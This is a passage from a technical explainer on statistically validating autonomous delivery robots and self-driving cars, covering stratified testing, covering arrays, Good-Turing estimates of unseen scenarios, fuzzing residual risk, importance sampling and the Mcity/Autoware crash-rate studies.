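A stratum can pass on average even if the system fails in some of its conditions, just as a whole domain can. If the robot copes with flat ice but falls on icy steps, an icy stratum made up mostly of flat pavements will look safe. Wiesbrock advises dividing strata further until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, but argues that even a rough model is better than none.

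Some learned robots behave so consistently that the outcome depends almost entirely on the exact scenario. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of a robot arm on 27 combinations of starting position and goal, with five trials of each. One of the two planners got the same result in all five trials of every combination. Its 135 trials therefore gave little more information than 27 would have, and its success rate mainly reflected which combinations the researchers chose.

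Other systems vary more from run to run. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, researchers gave a fresh agent a task that had already ended in failure and ran it twice. The two results matched in 90% of cases for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With either kind of system, testers need to draw a new icy scenario for each trip to support a claim about ice.

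### Borrowing evidence from other strata

With hundreds of strata, some will have only a few trips. Hierarchical models deal with this by treating the strata's failure rates as related. They estimate the typical rate and how much the strata differ, then pull each stratum's estimate towards the typical rate, most strongly where there are few trips. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to stabilize the scores of tasks that have few questions.

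Suppose the robot's other strata have failure rates close to 4%, and the model treats this as equivalent to 25 earlier trips with one failure. A new stratum with no failures in five trips then gets an estimate of 1/30, or 3.3%, which is more believable than zero. But if the robot fails on four of its first five icy trips, the estimate for ice is:

(1 + 4) / (25 + 5) ≈ 17%

The true rate is 80%. Even after 40 failures in 50 icy trips, the estimate would be only 55%.

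The model goes wrong because it assumes exchangeability, meaning that before testing, nobody had reason to expect ice to be different. Engineers who know that wheels slip on ice should model icy strata separately. Sharing evidence is most useful for strata that are similar for a known reason, such as two streets with the same paving.

Robot researchers have begun to use related models. *RoboArena* (2025) gives each policy an overall ability and an adjustment for each of several hidden groups of tasks. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) uses similarities between tasks and between policies to predict results for combinations that nobody has run. Both can save trials when the goal is to compare policies. They are riskier as grounds for a safety claim about one unusual stratum, because the prediction there comes mostly from dissimilar conditions.

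### Leaving out the conditions that fail

If the robot can't handle ice, its operator can remove ice from the ODD. The failure rate on the remaining trips is 4%, and a hard winter no longer raises it. However, the robot does not run on one day in ten, and someone or something has to recognise the ice. If the robot mistakenly makes one in five of the icy trips, its failure rate in the hard winter is about 5.7%, which is still within the limit.

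In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used tests to decide which conditions to leave out. They ran trained policies in simulation with different amounts of noise in their sensors and actions, 10,000 times in each condition, and approved only the conditions where they could show a failure rate below 5%. One policy, which steered a robot past hazards to a goal, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise and 3.0% with noise in its actions, so it passed in both conditions. With noise in both its actions and its sensors, it failed in 68% of runs.

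The resulting map is a published list of passing conditions, so GS and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction. With so many runs, the correction has little effect. For the noiseless condition, it raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

An ODD can also start small and grow. For systems that are hard to certify, Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend a process like the training of hospital doctors. Testers certify the least risky capability first and let the system use it under supervision while it records what it would have done with riskier capabilities. Testers then use those records to decide what to allow next. The delivery robot could work on dry days and record the routes it would have chosen on icy ones, which would provide evidence about its choices but not about whether its wheels would grip.

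### Who should set the weights and limits?

The weights are mostly matters of fact that an operator can estimate from delivery records and weather data, although Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks keep changing them. Few operators could list the probability of every combination of conditions. Wiesbrock's method, developed for automatic trains, requires only the overall frequency of each condition and a description of how some depend on others, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then works out the probabilities of the combinations.

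Developers shouldn't choose the weights after seeing the results, because they could make a weak robot pass by giving less weight to the conditions in which it fails. Wiesbrock suggests that the customer's model of the domain should be part of the requirements, so that developers and independent testers work from the same one. Even then, a condition that nobody has listed gets no weight.

How badly a robot may perform in its worst stratum is a question of values. If the icy 2% of trips all go to one steep street, the robot nearly always fails for the people who live there, and the average doesn't show this. Developers have an interest in a lenient limit. Morton and colleagues expect policymakers, not manufacturers, to decide when a safety-critical system is ready for release. Policymakers are also better placed to set a worst-case limit, ideally after consulting the street's residents.

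That limit can differ from the limit on the average. A regulator could require an average failure rate below 10% and a rate below 30% in every stratum. Showing that a stratum's rate is below 30% takes only nine trips without a failure. With a betting test, a robot that fails on 1% of trips everywhere would pass all 100 strata after about 1,000 trips on average, and the robot that fails on ice would almost certainly be caught. Since both requirements must be met, each can have its own 5% error rate.

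Whoever sets the limit should also approve the boundaries between strata. Suppose rainy trips make up 18% of all trips and the robot fails on 4% of those rainy trips. If its developers combined ice and rain into one "wet weather" stratum, that stratum's failure rate would be 11.6%, well below the 30% limit.

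## When have enough different conditions been tested?

A team can test only the strata it has thought of, and the number of strata grows quickly with each factor it adds. Ten factors, such as light, rainfall and kerb height, with five levels each, give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations, far too many for the delivery robot to try one by one.

Testers can at least measure how much of a list of conditions they have covered. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) does this for recorded test drives. With n yes-or-no features there are up to 2^n classes of scenario, so three features give up to eight classes, and a recording that contains only one of the eight covers 12.5%. The method arranges the features in a tree to exclude impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road.

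### Covering pairs instead of everything

Covering the conditions takes far fewer runs if most failures need only two or three of them to coincide. A covering array is a table of runs that includes every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three, at least once. Each run sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs.

| Cover every combination of | Combinations | Lower limit on runs | Typical computer-generated table |
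|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors | 1,125 | 25 | about 50 runs |
| 3 factors | 15,000 | 125 | about 300 |
| 4 factors | 131,250 | 625 | about 1,800 |
| All 10 factors | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

If the robot always fails on steep streets at night, at least one of the 50 pairwise runs will reveal it. A team that picked levels at random would need about 250 runs for a 95% chance of covering every pair.

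The guarantee does not extend to failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Fifty runs contain at most 6,000 triples, or 40% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that the robot fails every time the pair occurs. The average pair appears only twice in 50 runs, so if the robot fails on half of its steep night trips, there is about a one in four chance that it will complete every such trip in the table without failing.

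### Spreading runs through a continuous space

For factors with no natural levels, such as kerb height and walking speed, testers use space-filling designs, which spread the runs out so that no large region is empty. One common type, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. With 50 runs and kerbs of up to 15 centimetres, the robot meets one kerb in every 3-millimetre band.

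Each factor then looks thoroughly tested, but most combinations of factors remain untested. Cutting each of ten ranges in half creates 1,024 boxes, and 50 runs leave at least 974 of them empty. A team would need at least ten billion runs to ensure that every possible scenario has a single run within 5% of the range on all ten factors. Space-filling designs are therefore most useful when performance changes smoothly, because each run then provides evidence about a wide area around it.

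The usual designs also require testers to choose the number of runs beforehand. A 2024 review by Flowers and Haman, in the defence testers' research library Test Science, covers sequential versions, which add a few runs at a time. For kerbs of up to 16 centimetres, testers using a simple sequential design would try 8 centimetres, then 4 and 12, then 2, 10, 6 and 14. They can stop at any point and still have a fairly even spread of heights. The heights don't depend on whether the robot failed, so the design doesn't determine how many runs are enough. For simulations that end in success or failure, Miller and Duffy, in the same library, recommend choosing the number of runs based on the desired margin of error. A margin of 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 randomly drawn runs if the failure rate is near 50%.

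### Why full coverage gives no failure probability

The robot could pass all 50 runs of a pairwise table, covering 100% of pairs, and still have a high failure probability θ. The most common combination of conditions in the town, perhaps a dry, bright day on a flat, quiet street, might make up 30% of real trips but not appear as a row in the table. The table would include every pair of conditions from that combination, but only in rows where at least one other condition differs. If the robot fails whenever the full combination occurs, θ is at least 30%.

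Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage measures which parts of a domain testers have tried but doesn't provide an estimate of the remaining risk. They also object that the coverage percentage depends on arbitrary choices about where to divide continuous parameters. With four levels per factor instead of five, the robot's town has 1,048,576 combinations, and the same runs can appear to cover about nine times as much of it.

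A single run may not even represent its own neighbourhood. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify two assumptions behind most test methods:

- **Rationality:** a vehicle that passes a difficult test will pass easier versions of it. A robot that stops for a dog two metres away will also stop for one four metres away.
- **Determinacy:** a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre will also complete it if the test starts partway through.

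Most of the eight openly available autopilots tested did not satisfy these properties, so an engineer who tests only the hardest case in each class may miss failures in the easier ones.

Very hard cases can also lead to false rejections, because some are impossible for any vehicle with those brakes. Other tests may be too easy to reveal faults. If a car reaches a green light at a distance and speed that require no reaction, it passes whether it is driving well or ignoring the light. Li and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently obtain strong enough guarantees for essential autopilot properties, and recommend that developers design for rationality and determinacy from the start.

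### Do chosen tests beat random ones?

Software engineers have argued about this since the 1980s. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into classes and try a few from each. In random testing, they choose inputs without regard to class. An early comparison by Duran and Ntafos found the two almost equally good, even though partition testing uses knowledge of the program.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) traces the problem to classes that mix successes and failures. If all inputs in each class behaved alike, one test per class would be enough. But showing that they behave alike amounts to proving the program correct, which would make the tests unnecessary. When a class is mixed, a successful test is weak evidence about the rest of the class.

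Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between looking for failures and gaining confidence. Strange inputs are good for finding failures, but only tests that mimic ordinary use can show how the program will perform in ordinary use. Partition testing finds failures best when engineers define narrow classes of inputs to target faults they have good reason to expect. They still consider partition testing essential in development, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up by chance. Once engineers have fixed the faults they were looking for, though, passing the same tests again adds little confidence.

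*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that several earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if the team gives each class a number of tests proportional to its share of use and draws them at random within the class. For example, the robot that fails on 80% of icy trips and 4% of others has a 94.2% chance of failing at least once in 50 random trips in a town where 2% of trips are icy. With one icy trip and 49 others, the chance is 97.3%.

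The time each test takes also matters. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how long the analysis behind a systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. If choosing and running a systematic scenario takes ten minutes and a random one takes one minute, the systematic scenario has to reveal as much as ten random ones to be equally efficient.

### Finding more failures, or the ones that matter

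*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead compares methods by how often the program would fail after engineers had fixed everything the tests found. A method that is excellent at finding failures can still do badly by this standard.

Suppose a robot fails on 4% of trips because of one common fault, and on another 0.1% because of ten obscure ones. A set of specially designed tests finds all ten obscure faults but misses the common one, so after repairs the robot still fails on 4% of trips. Fifty random trips would have an 87% chance of revealing the common fault, and repairing whatever faults they revealed would leave an average failure rate of about 0.6%.

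Frankl and colleagues found cases where each kind of testing was better. Their model assumes that a repair removes a whole "failure region", a set of inputs on which the program fails, and creates no new failures. They avoid counting faults because two teams may repair the same failure differently and disagree about how many faults there were.

Zhao and colleagues apply a simplified version to self-driving cars. A car has one failure region, which random driving hits with probability q per scenario. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is:

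q × (1 − q)^t

The second factor is the chance that testing misses the region, which in scenario-based testing becomes the chance that all the chosen tests miss it. If the failure can occur anywhere, chosen tests are better than random ones whenever each is more likely to reveal it. For example, a team that suspects its robot overlooks grey coats can dress its test pedestrians in grey, but if they all wear bright jackets, random trips are more likely to reveal the problem.

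In both worked cases, the failure occurs in only one class of scenario, and the chosen tests are divided equally among all the classes. Chosen tests are more likely than random trips to find the failure if the faulty class makes up a much smaller share of real use than of the tests, and less likely if it makes up a much larger share. The table compares two chosen tests in each of 100 classes with 200 random trips. The robot fails on 30% of trips in the faulty class.

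| Faulty class's share of real trips | Random trips miss the fault | Chosen tests miss it | Expected failure rate after random trips | After chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 49% | 0.028% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 49% | 0.007% | 1.5% |

A team that doesn't know where its system's faults are has reason to use both methods. The chosen tests can expose faults in rare classes, and the random trips catch the faults that users would meet most often. Only the random trips can be used to estimate θ without reweighting.

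### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Testers can sample trips from the operational profile, rather than work through a list, and stop when they no longer meet anything new. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) takes this approach using the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to collect every coupon. The paper calculates how many scenarios must be recorded for a dataset to include, with a given confidence, every category more common than a chosen frequency.

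At most 100 types of trip can each make up 1% or more of the robot's trips. About 760 random trips give at least a 95% chance of seeing all of these types. But rarer types could together account for most trips, and this calculation does not estimate their share.

The Good-Turing estimate does. It is simply:

estimated share of unseen types = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

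If 40 types of condition appeared exactly once in 1,000 random trips, there is about a 4% chance that the next trip will be of a type the team has never seen. This estimate comes from treating each of the 1,000 trips as if it came after the other 999. Its type would be new for 40 of the 1,000 trips, the ones whose type appeared only once.

Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma, according to his wartime colleague I. J. Good. McAllester and Schapire retell the story in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. German naval operators had to pick a three-letter sequence from a book that listed them all in random order, and they favoured certain entries, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had been used before.

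### How far off can the estimate be?

On average, the Good-Turing estimate exceeds the true unseen share by no more than one divided by the number of runs, or 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 trips. Individual estimates can be further off. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a formula for the typical error that also uses the number of types seen twice. If the robot's testers saw 30 types twice, the typical error is about 1 percentage point. It is largest, at about 2.5 points, when all types are equally common and there are slightly more types than runs.

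A guarantee that holds for any operational profile is much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to facts that are rare in training data, and its bound gives a 95% margin of 16 percentage points after 1,000 runs, so an estimate of 4% would be compatible with anything from zero to 20%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 257,000 runs.

These margins are in percentage points, but when the unseen share is small, a tester needs relative accuracy to tell one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee relative accuracy for every distribution. For example, if no type has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but a single type that makes up 0.3% of trips has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trips.

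The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type, so the same 1,000 trips can correctly give very different estimates. If the team classifies trips only as wet or dry and day or night, it will soon have seen all four types, and the estimate will be zero. If it uses all ten factors with five levels each, most trips could be the only ones of their type, and the estimate could be close to 100%.

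Carmakers face this choice under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without a breakdown. They are expected to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, but the 2023 review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found no objective definition of "unknown". A manufacturer and a testing body may each have their own database of known scenarios. The review also found that no automated scenario generator covers the real world completely.

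### Unseen is not the same as unsafe

The robot will probably cope with most new conditions, so a 4% chance of meeting one does not imply a 4% chance of failure. If all 1,000 random trips succeeded, the ordinary 95% upper bound on θ is 0.3%, far below the estimated 4% chance of a new condition. The robot can also fail in a familiar condition, for example by tipping over at a wet kerb after safely crossing another.

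Testers can bring the Good-Turing estimate closer to the risk of failure by counting types of failure instead of types of condition. The estimate then approximates the chance that the next trip will reveal a new kind of failure, which is roughly the risk that would remain if engineers fixed every kind seen so far.

This version helps with a problem raised by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars. Koopman argues that rare surprises may have a heavy tail: there may be so many kinds, each extremely rare, that fixing them one at a time hardly reduces their total. Compare two robots that both meet a dangerous surprise on 1% of trips. Their testers make 30,000 trips and fix each kind of surprise perfectly after seeing it:

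| | 100 kinds, each on 1 trip in 10,000 | 100,000 kinds, each on 1 trip in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds found and fixed | about 95 | about 300 |
| Surprise rate afterwards | 0.05% | 0.997% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | about 15 | about 300 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.05% | 1% |

The second team has fixed three times as many problems but has improved its system very little. A count of repairs would not show this, but the Good-Turing estimate does, as long as the testers keep recording repeats of surprises they have already fixed. Only data can settle whether real streets resemble the first column or the second, and the number of surprises seen only once is some of the best evidence a team can collect.

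### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge whether another week in a rainforest is likely to turn up a new species of beetle. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. It treats paths through the program's code as species. In one example, the estimated chance of finding a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. An engineer can stop testing when this estimate falls below an acceptable risk.

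Böhme treats the chance of finding a new path as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. This works if triggering a new bug always counts as discovering something new. The limit doesn't apply to a robot if the types describe only its surroundings, because the robot can fail in surroundings it has already met.

The estimate can also be far too high when discoveries arrive together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example that counts small pieces of code instead of whole paths. After 99 runs, four pieces have appeared only once. The hundredth run enters a new part of the program and raises that number to 1,021, so the estimated probability of a discovery jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three, which gives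 an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, testers using the ordinary estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as testers using the corrected one. Similarly, if a delivery robot meets cobbles, gulls and mooring ropes for the first time on a trip to a harbour, they should count as one trip with discoveries, not as three separate discoveries.

A more dangerous error arises when the testing tool uses earlier results to choose new inputs. Many modern fuzzers do this by keeping any input that reaches new code and generating variations of it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as testing continues, but the standard estimate gives early runs as much weight as recent ones. This substantially understates the risk, and an engineer who relied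 on the estimate might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level.

The same could happen with a scenario generator that searches for novelty. Suppose its first 900 runs stay on ordinary streets and include nine types seen only once. It then reaches the harbour, and 20 of the next 100 runs are each the only one of their type. The overall estimate is 29/1,000, or 2.9%, but the last 100 runs suggest that about one run in five is of a new type.

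Researchers are still looking for reliable corrections. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues study how well testers can predict future discoveries, so that they could plan to stop when, say, fewer than ten new branches of code appear in 15 minutes. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

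A robotics team has a simpler option if it can sample real trips. After choosing its test scenarios, it can draw fresh trips at random from delivery records and check whether the tests included each trip's type. If 299 fresh trips contain no untested type, the team can be 95% confident that untested types make up less than 1% of real trips. This holds however the team chose its tests, and the robot doesn't have to make the sampled trips. If the sample contains an untested type and the team adds scenarios, it needs to draw a new random sample and allow for the extra attempt when calculating its confidence.

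## What happens when past results choose the next scenario?

Testers can find failures much faster by using earlier results to choose the next scenario than by drawing trips at random. But the share of their test runs that fail no longer matches the share of real trips that will fail. They can correct for this only if they know how likely they were to choose each scenario.

### How a search finds failures

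Bayesian optimisation suits scenarios that are slow or expensive to run. Testers score each run on a continuous scale, such as the smallest gap between the delivery robot and a pedestrian. A statistical model fitted to the scores so far predicts the gap in each untested scenario, with a margin of uncertainty. One simple rule is to run the scenario with the smallest plausible gap, which is the predicted gap minus twice its uncertainty.

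Suppose the model predicts a gap of 40 centimetres for a fast walker in daylight, with an uncertainty of 5 centimetres, and a gap of 60 centimetres for a jogger at dusk, with an uncertainty of 25. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives smallest plausible gaps of 30 and 10 centimetres, so the testers run the jogger scenario next. They then add the result to the model and use the new predictions to choose the following scenario.

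Adaptive stress testing searches through sequences of events in a simulator. At each step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm disturbs the robot's surroundings, for example by making a dog swerve or adding noise to a sensor. The algorithm's score goes up if the robot crashes and down for each unlikely disturbance. Over many simulated encounters, it learns which plausible sequences lead to a crash.

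Suppose a search that uses past results to choose the next scenario finds a crash in which a dog swerves three times, and each swerve has a natural probability of one in ten. That sequence occurs in one in 1,000 encounters with a dog. If the robot always crashes when it occurs, the crash rate for encounters with a dog is at least one in 1,000, but it could be much higher because other sequences may also cause crashes.

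The number of crashes is even less informative, because a better search algorithm would find more crashes with the same robot. The crashes may also be near-duplicates: a search might produce 300 in 1,000 runs, all of them variations on the same swerve.

### Weighting the icy trips

The robot that fails on 80% of icy trips and 4% of others has a true failure rate of 5.5%, because only 2% of its trips are icy. If a team runs half its tests on ice, the raw failure rate is:

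0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 42%

Importance sampling corrects this by giving each result a weight:

weight = (probability of the scenario in real use) / (probability of the scenario in the test)

An icy trip gets a weight of 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, and any other trip gets 0.98/0.50 = 1.96. In 100 test trips, the team would expect 40 failures on ice and two elsewhere, so the weighted estimate is:

(40 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.96) / 100 = 5.5%

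The same method works for any number of scenarios. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in the operational profile, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the robot's chance of failing in it. Then:

θ = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The last expression is the expected weighted result when the team draws scenarios with probabilities q(x). The average of n weighted results therefore estimates θ, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the robot can fail in real use.

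Although the average is correct, 100 of these trips estimate θ only about as precisely as 70 random ones. This is because about 71% of this robot's real failures happen away from ice, where the team has run only half its tests and each failure counts almost double.

Importance sampling helps most when failures are rare and testers know where they occur. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on one trip in 1,000, and the robot hits the child 1% of the time. That makes one collision per 100,000 trips. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 collisions, or ten million random simulated trips. If half the simulated trips include a child running out, it takes only 20,000 trips, and each collision has a weight of 0.002.

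*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used a neural network to design the sampling distribution and needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a 10% relative error. For rare errors by a traffic-sign classifier, it needed more than 600 times fewer.

### When may earlier results change the odds?

The team can change the share of icy trips as it goes. It might start with a 50% chance of ice, then raise the chance to 80% after a failure and lower it to 20% after a success. The weights change too, and the average weighted result stays the same:

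| Chance that the next trip is icy | Weight on ice | Weight elsewhere | Average weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.225 | 5.52% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 5.52% |
| 80% | 0.025 | 4.9 | 5.52% |

The next weighted result has an expected value of θ, whatever the earlier results were. The average over a fixed number of trips is therefore unbiased, even though earlier results influenced the choice of scenarios. This works only if the team sets the scenario probabilities before each draw, uses them to calculate the weight, and keeps the result however the trip turns out.

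Ordinary Bayesian optimisation breaks this condition because it selects one scenario and gives all the others a probability of zero. A team could meet the condition by tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to follow the search or draw a trip from the profile. But in a domain with a vast number of scenarios, the searched runs would have weights close to zero and the random ones would count double. The search would still find faults, but nearly all the information about θ would come from the random runs.

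Among recent methods for evaluating robot policies, AnyRank uses past results to choose the next policy but not the next scene, so its scores need no weights if testers draw the scenes at random. The 2025 work on active experiment selection instead uses past results to choose combinations of task and policy that should be informative, so its raw average doesn't estimate a policy's overall success rate. Its final estimates depend on the accuracy of its statistical model.

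### Betting on weighted results

Weighted results can also be used in a betting test, whose capital is an e-process. After each trip, the testers multiply their capital by:

1 + L × (0.10 − weight × X)

X is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The weighted results still average θ, so the 5% limit on false acceptances at a capital of 20 still holds. The testers can change both the odds of ice and the bet L before each trip.

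The largest possible weight limits the bet, because the capital must never fall below zero. With half the trips on ice, L can be at most 1/(1.96 − 0.10), or about 0.54. A bet of 0.3 gives these multipliers:

| Result | Weighted score | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Success anywhere | 0 | 1.030 |
| Failure on ice | 0.04 | 1.018 |
| Failure elsewhere | 1.96 | 0.442 |

A failure on ice slightly increases the capital because it counts as 0.04, which is below the 0.10 allowed per trip. This is correct because the robot is being tested against a limit on its average. If the robot is bad, failures elsewhere more than offset the increase.

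With this bet, the robot passes after about 380 trips on average, compared with about 230 for a betting test on random trips. It needs more trips because the test is also designed to learn more about ice.

### How a small error can hide a large one

Importance sampling is dangerous when testers are wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the robot in the child example also overlooks people in grey coats, which raises its true collision rate from one to two per 100,000 trips.

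The team runs 20,000 simulated trips, half of them with a child running out. It sees about 100 collisions with children, but there is a 90% chance that the 10,000 ordinary trips include no grey-coat collision. If they include none, the team reports one collision per 100,000 trips with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is twice as high.

If one grey-coat collision occurs, it has a weight of almost 2, as much as 1,000 collisions with children, and the estimate jumps to 11 per 100,000. Over many repetitions the estimates average two per 100,000, as expected in theory, but hardly any team gets an estimate close to that average.

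If every simulated trip included a child running out, ordinary trips would never be sampled. More runs would not reveal the grey coats, and reweighting the results could not correct the estimate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that this problem can be almost undetectable. In an example of the kind they analyse, a robot collides with pedestrians who walk more than four standard deviations faster than average or more than three slower. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, about three in 100,000 encounters end in a collision with a fast walker and about 135 with a slow one.

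A search that finds the fast walkers first might centre all its later samples on their speed. The chance that any of 10,000 such runs would include a dangerously slow walker is about one in 80 million. The search would therefore estimate a collision rate of about three in 100,000, with an apparent error of only 2%, when the true rate is 44 times as high.

Arief and colleagues also tested common adaptive methods on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method repeatedly moves its sampling distribution towards the failures, or near-failures, found so far. A simple version found only one region and gave estimates of the failure probability about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. The method performed well when its sampling distribution could form two clusters, but testers seldom know how many clusters they need. Another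 method, which copies and continues the runs that come closest to failure, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

Their own method aims to give an upper bound on the failure rate. A neural network learns the outline of the failure region, and the method enlarges that outline until it should contain every failure. It then samples around each of the most likely points of failure. In a simulated car-following test, they calculated that the method could check a crash rate of one in 100 million with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, while random sampling would take 3.7 months.

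The guarantee assumes that if a scenario causes a failure, every more extreme scenario does too. Most of the autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested did not satisfy a similar assumption, called "rationality".

Some outside knowledge of this kind is unavoidable. A test that visits some scenarios more often must visit others less often, because probabilities add up to 1. If the failures could be anywhere, they could be in the scenarios visited less often, and the test would still need at least about 3/p runs to show that the failure rate is below p.

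### Why stopping on a small error makes it worse

Teams often stop a rare-event simulation once the estimated error falls below a target, such as 10% of the estimate. In the grey-coat example, about 90% of teams would reach this target after about 20,000 runs without seeing a grey-coat collision. They would stop and report one collision per 100,000 trips.

The other 10% would see such a collision, and their estimated error would jump to about 90%. They would have to continue for around five million runs, and would then report roughly the correct rate of two. The average of all the teams' reports would be about 1.1. If every team had stopped after 20,000 runs, the average would have been two.

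This rule makes teams that have missed a failure stop testing earlier than teams that have found it. Fixing the number of runs in advance removes this bias but doesn't make a missed failure any easier to find.

The weighted betting test protects against testers neglecting ordinary trips, because the largest possible weight limits the bets. If testers reserve half the runs for scenarios in which children run into the road, the test needs at least 600,000 runs, twice the usual minimum, to show that the collision rate is below one in 100,000. If they gave ordinary trips an even smaller share of the runs, the largest weight would rise and the test would take even longer.

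### Accelerated driving tests

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to real cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They drove an automated car around test tracks among virtual vehicles. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test site, said that virtual traffic can be trained to create situations that rarely happen on the road.

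An algorithm learns nothing about crashes from most moments of driving, so Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful ones from the training data. Testing with their virtual drivers could estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural driving.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a related method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They simulated the Mcity site, including six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers sometimes failed to notice other vehicles or traffic lights. Liu and colleagues adjusted these lapses until the drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's actual rate of 3.00.

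The simulator then made dangerous moments more common:

1. At each moment, it estimated which nearby vehicle was most likely to cause a crash. This estimate combined the natural probability of each manoeuvre with the chance that it would lead to a crash, using a model of a human driver in place of Autoware.
2. It multiplied the probability of the dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000, up to a maximum of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere.
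3. It divided the natural probability of what the vehicle actually did by the raised probability, and multiplied these ratios together to get a weight for the whole lap.

For example, a driver might have a one-in-a-million chance of pulling out in front of Autoware. The simulator raises this to three in 1,000. If the driver pulls out, the lap's weight is divided by 3,000. If not, the weight rises by 0.3%.

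Long products like this can grow very large. At the 10% maximum, the weight rises by about 11% each time a dangerous manoeuvre could happen but doesn't. After 50 such times in one lap, the weight would be nearly 200, and a crash at the end of that lap could dominate the estimate.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps exposed specific faults too. For example, Autoware sometimes replanned its route and froze after a vehicle edged into a small roundabout. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it.

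Liu and colleagues report the number of laps but no stopping rule. That matters little here, because no reasonable stopping rule could explain a 1,000-fold difference. Random simulation would also have worked, because Autoware crashed often enough to produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce that many. The stopping rule and the risk of missed failures would matter much more for a system that safe.

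They also excluded laps in which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. Excluding laps because of what happened in them breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate. The crash rate could be too high or too low, since a stuck car might have been more or less likely to crash if the lap had continued. The test fed Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so the result doesn't include errors in its vision. The weights can't correct for such differences between the simulator and the road.

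An earlier paper on the simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 6,000 laps, which is about 2,000 times the human rate. Both papers report 936 hours of computing, so their laps may overlap. More than half of the change in the ratio between the two papers comes from the human benchmark, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier paper and 3.00 in the later one.

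### A stopping rule for driving skills

The Mcity project has a separate test of 14 driving skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Testers choose cases at several levels of difficulty and run each one three times. A collision in any run means the system fails that skill.

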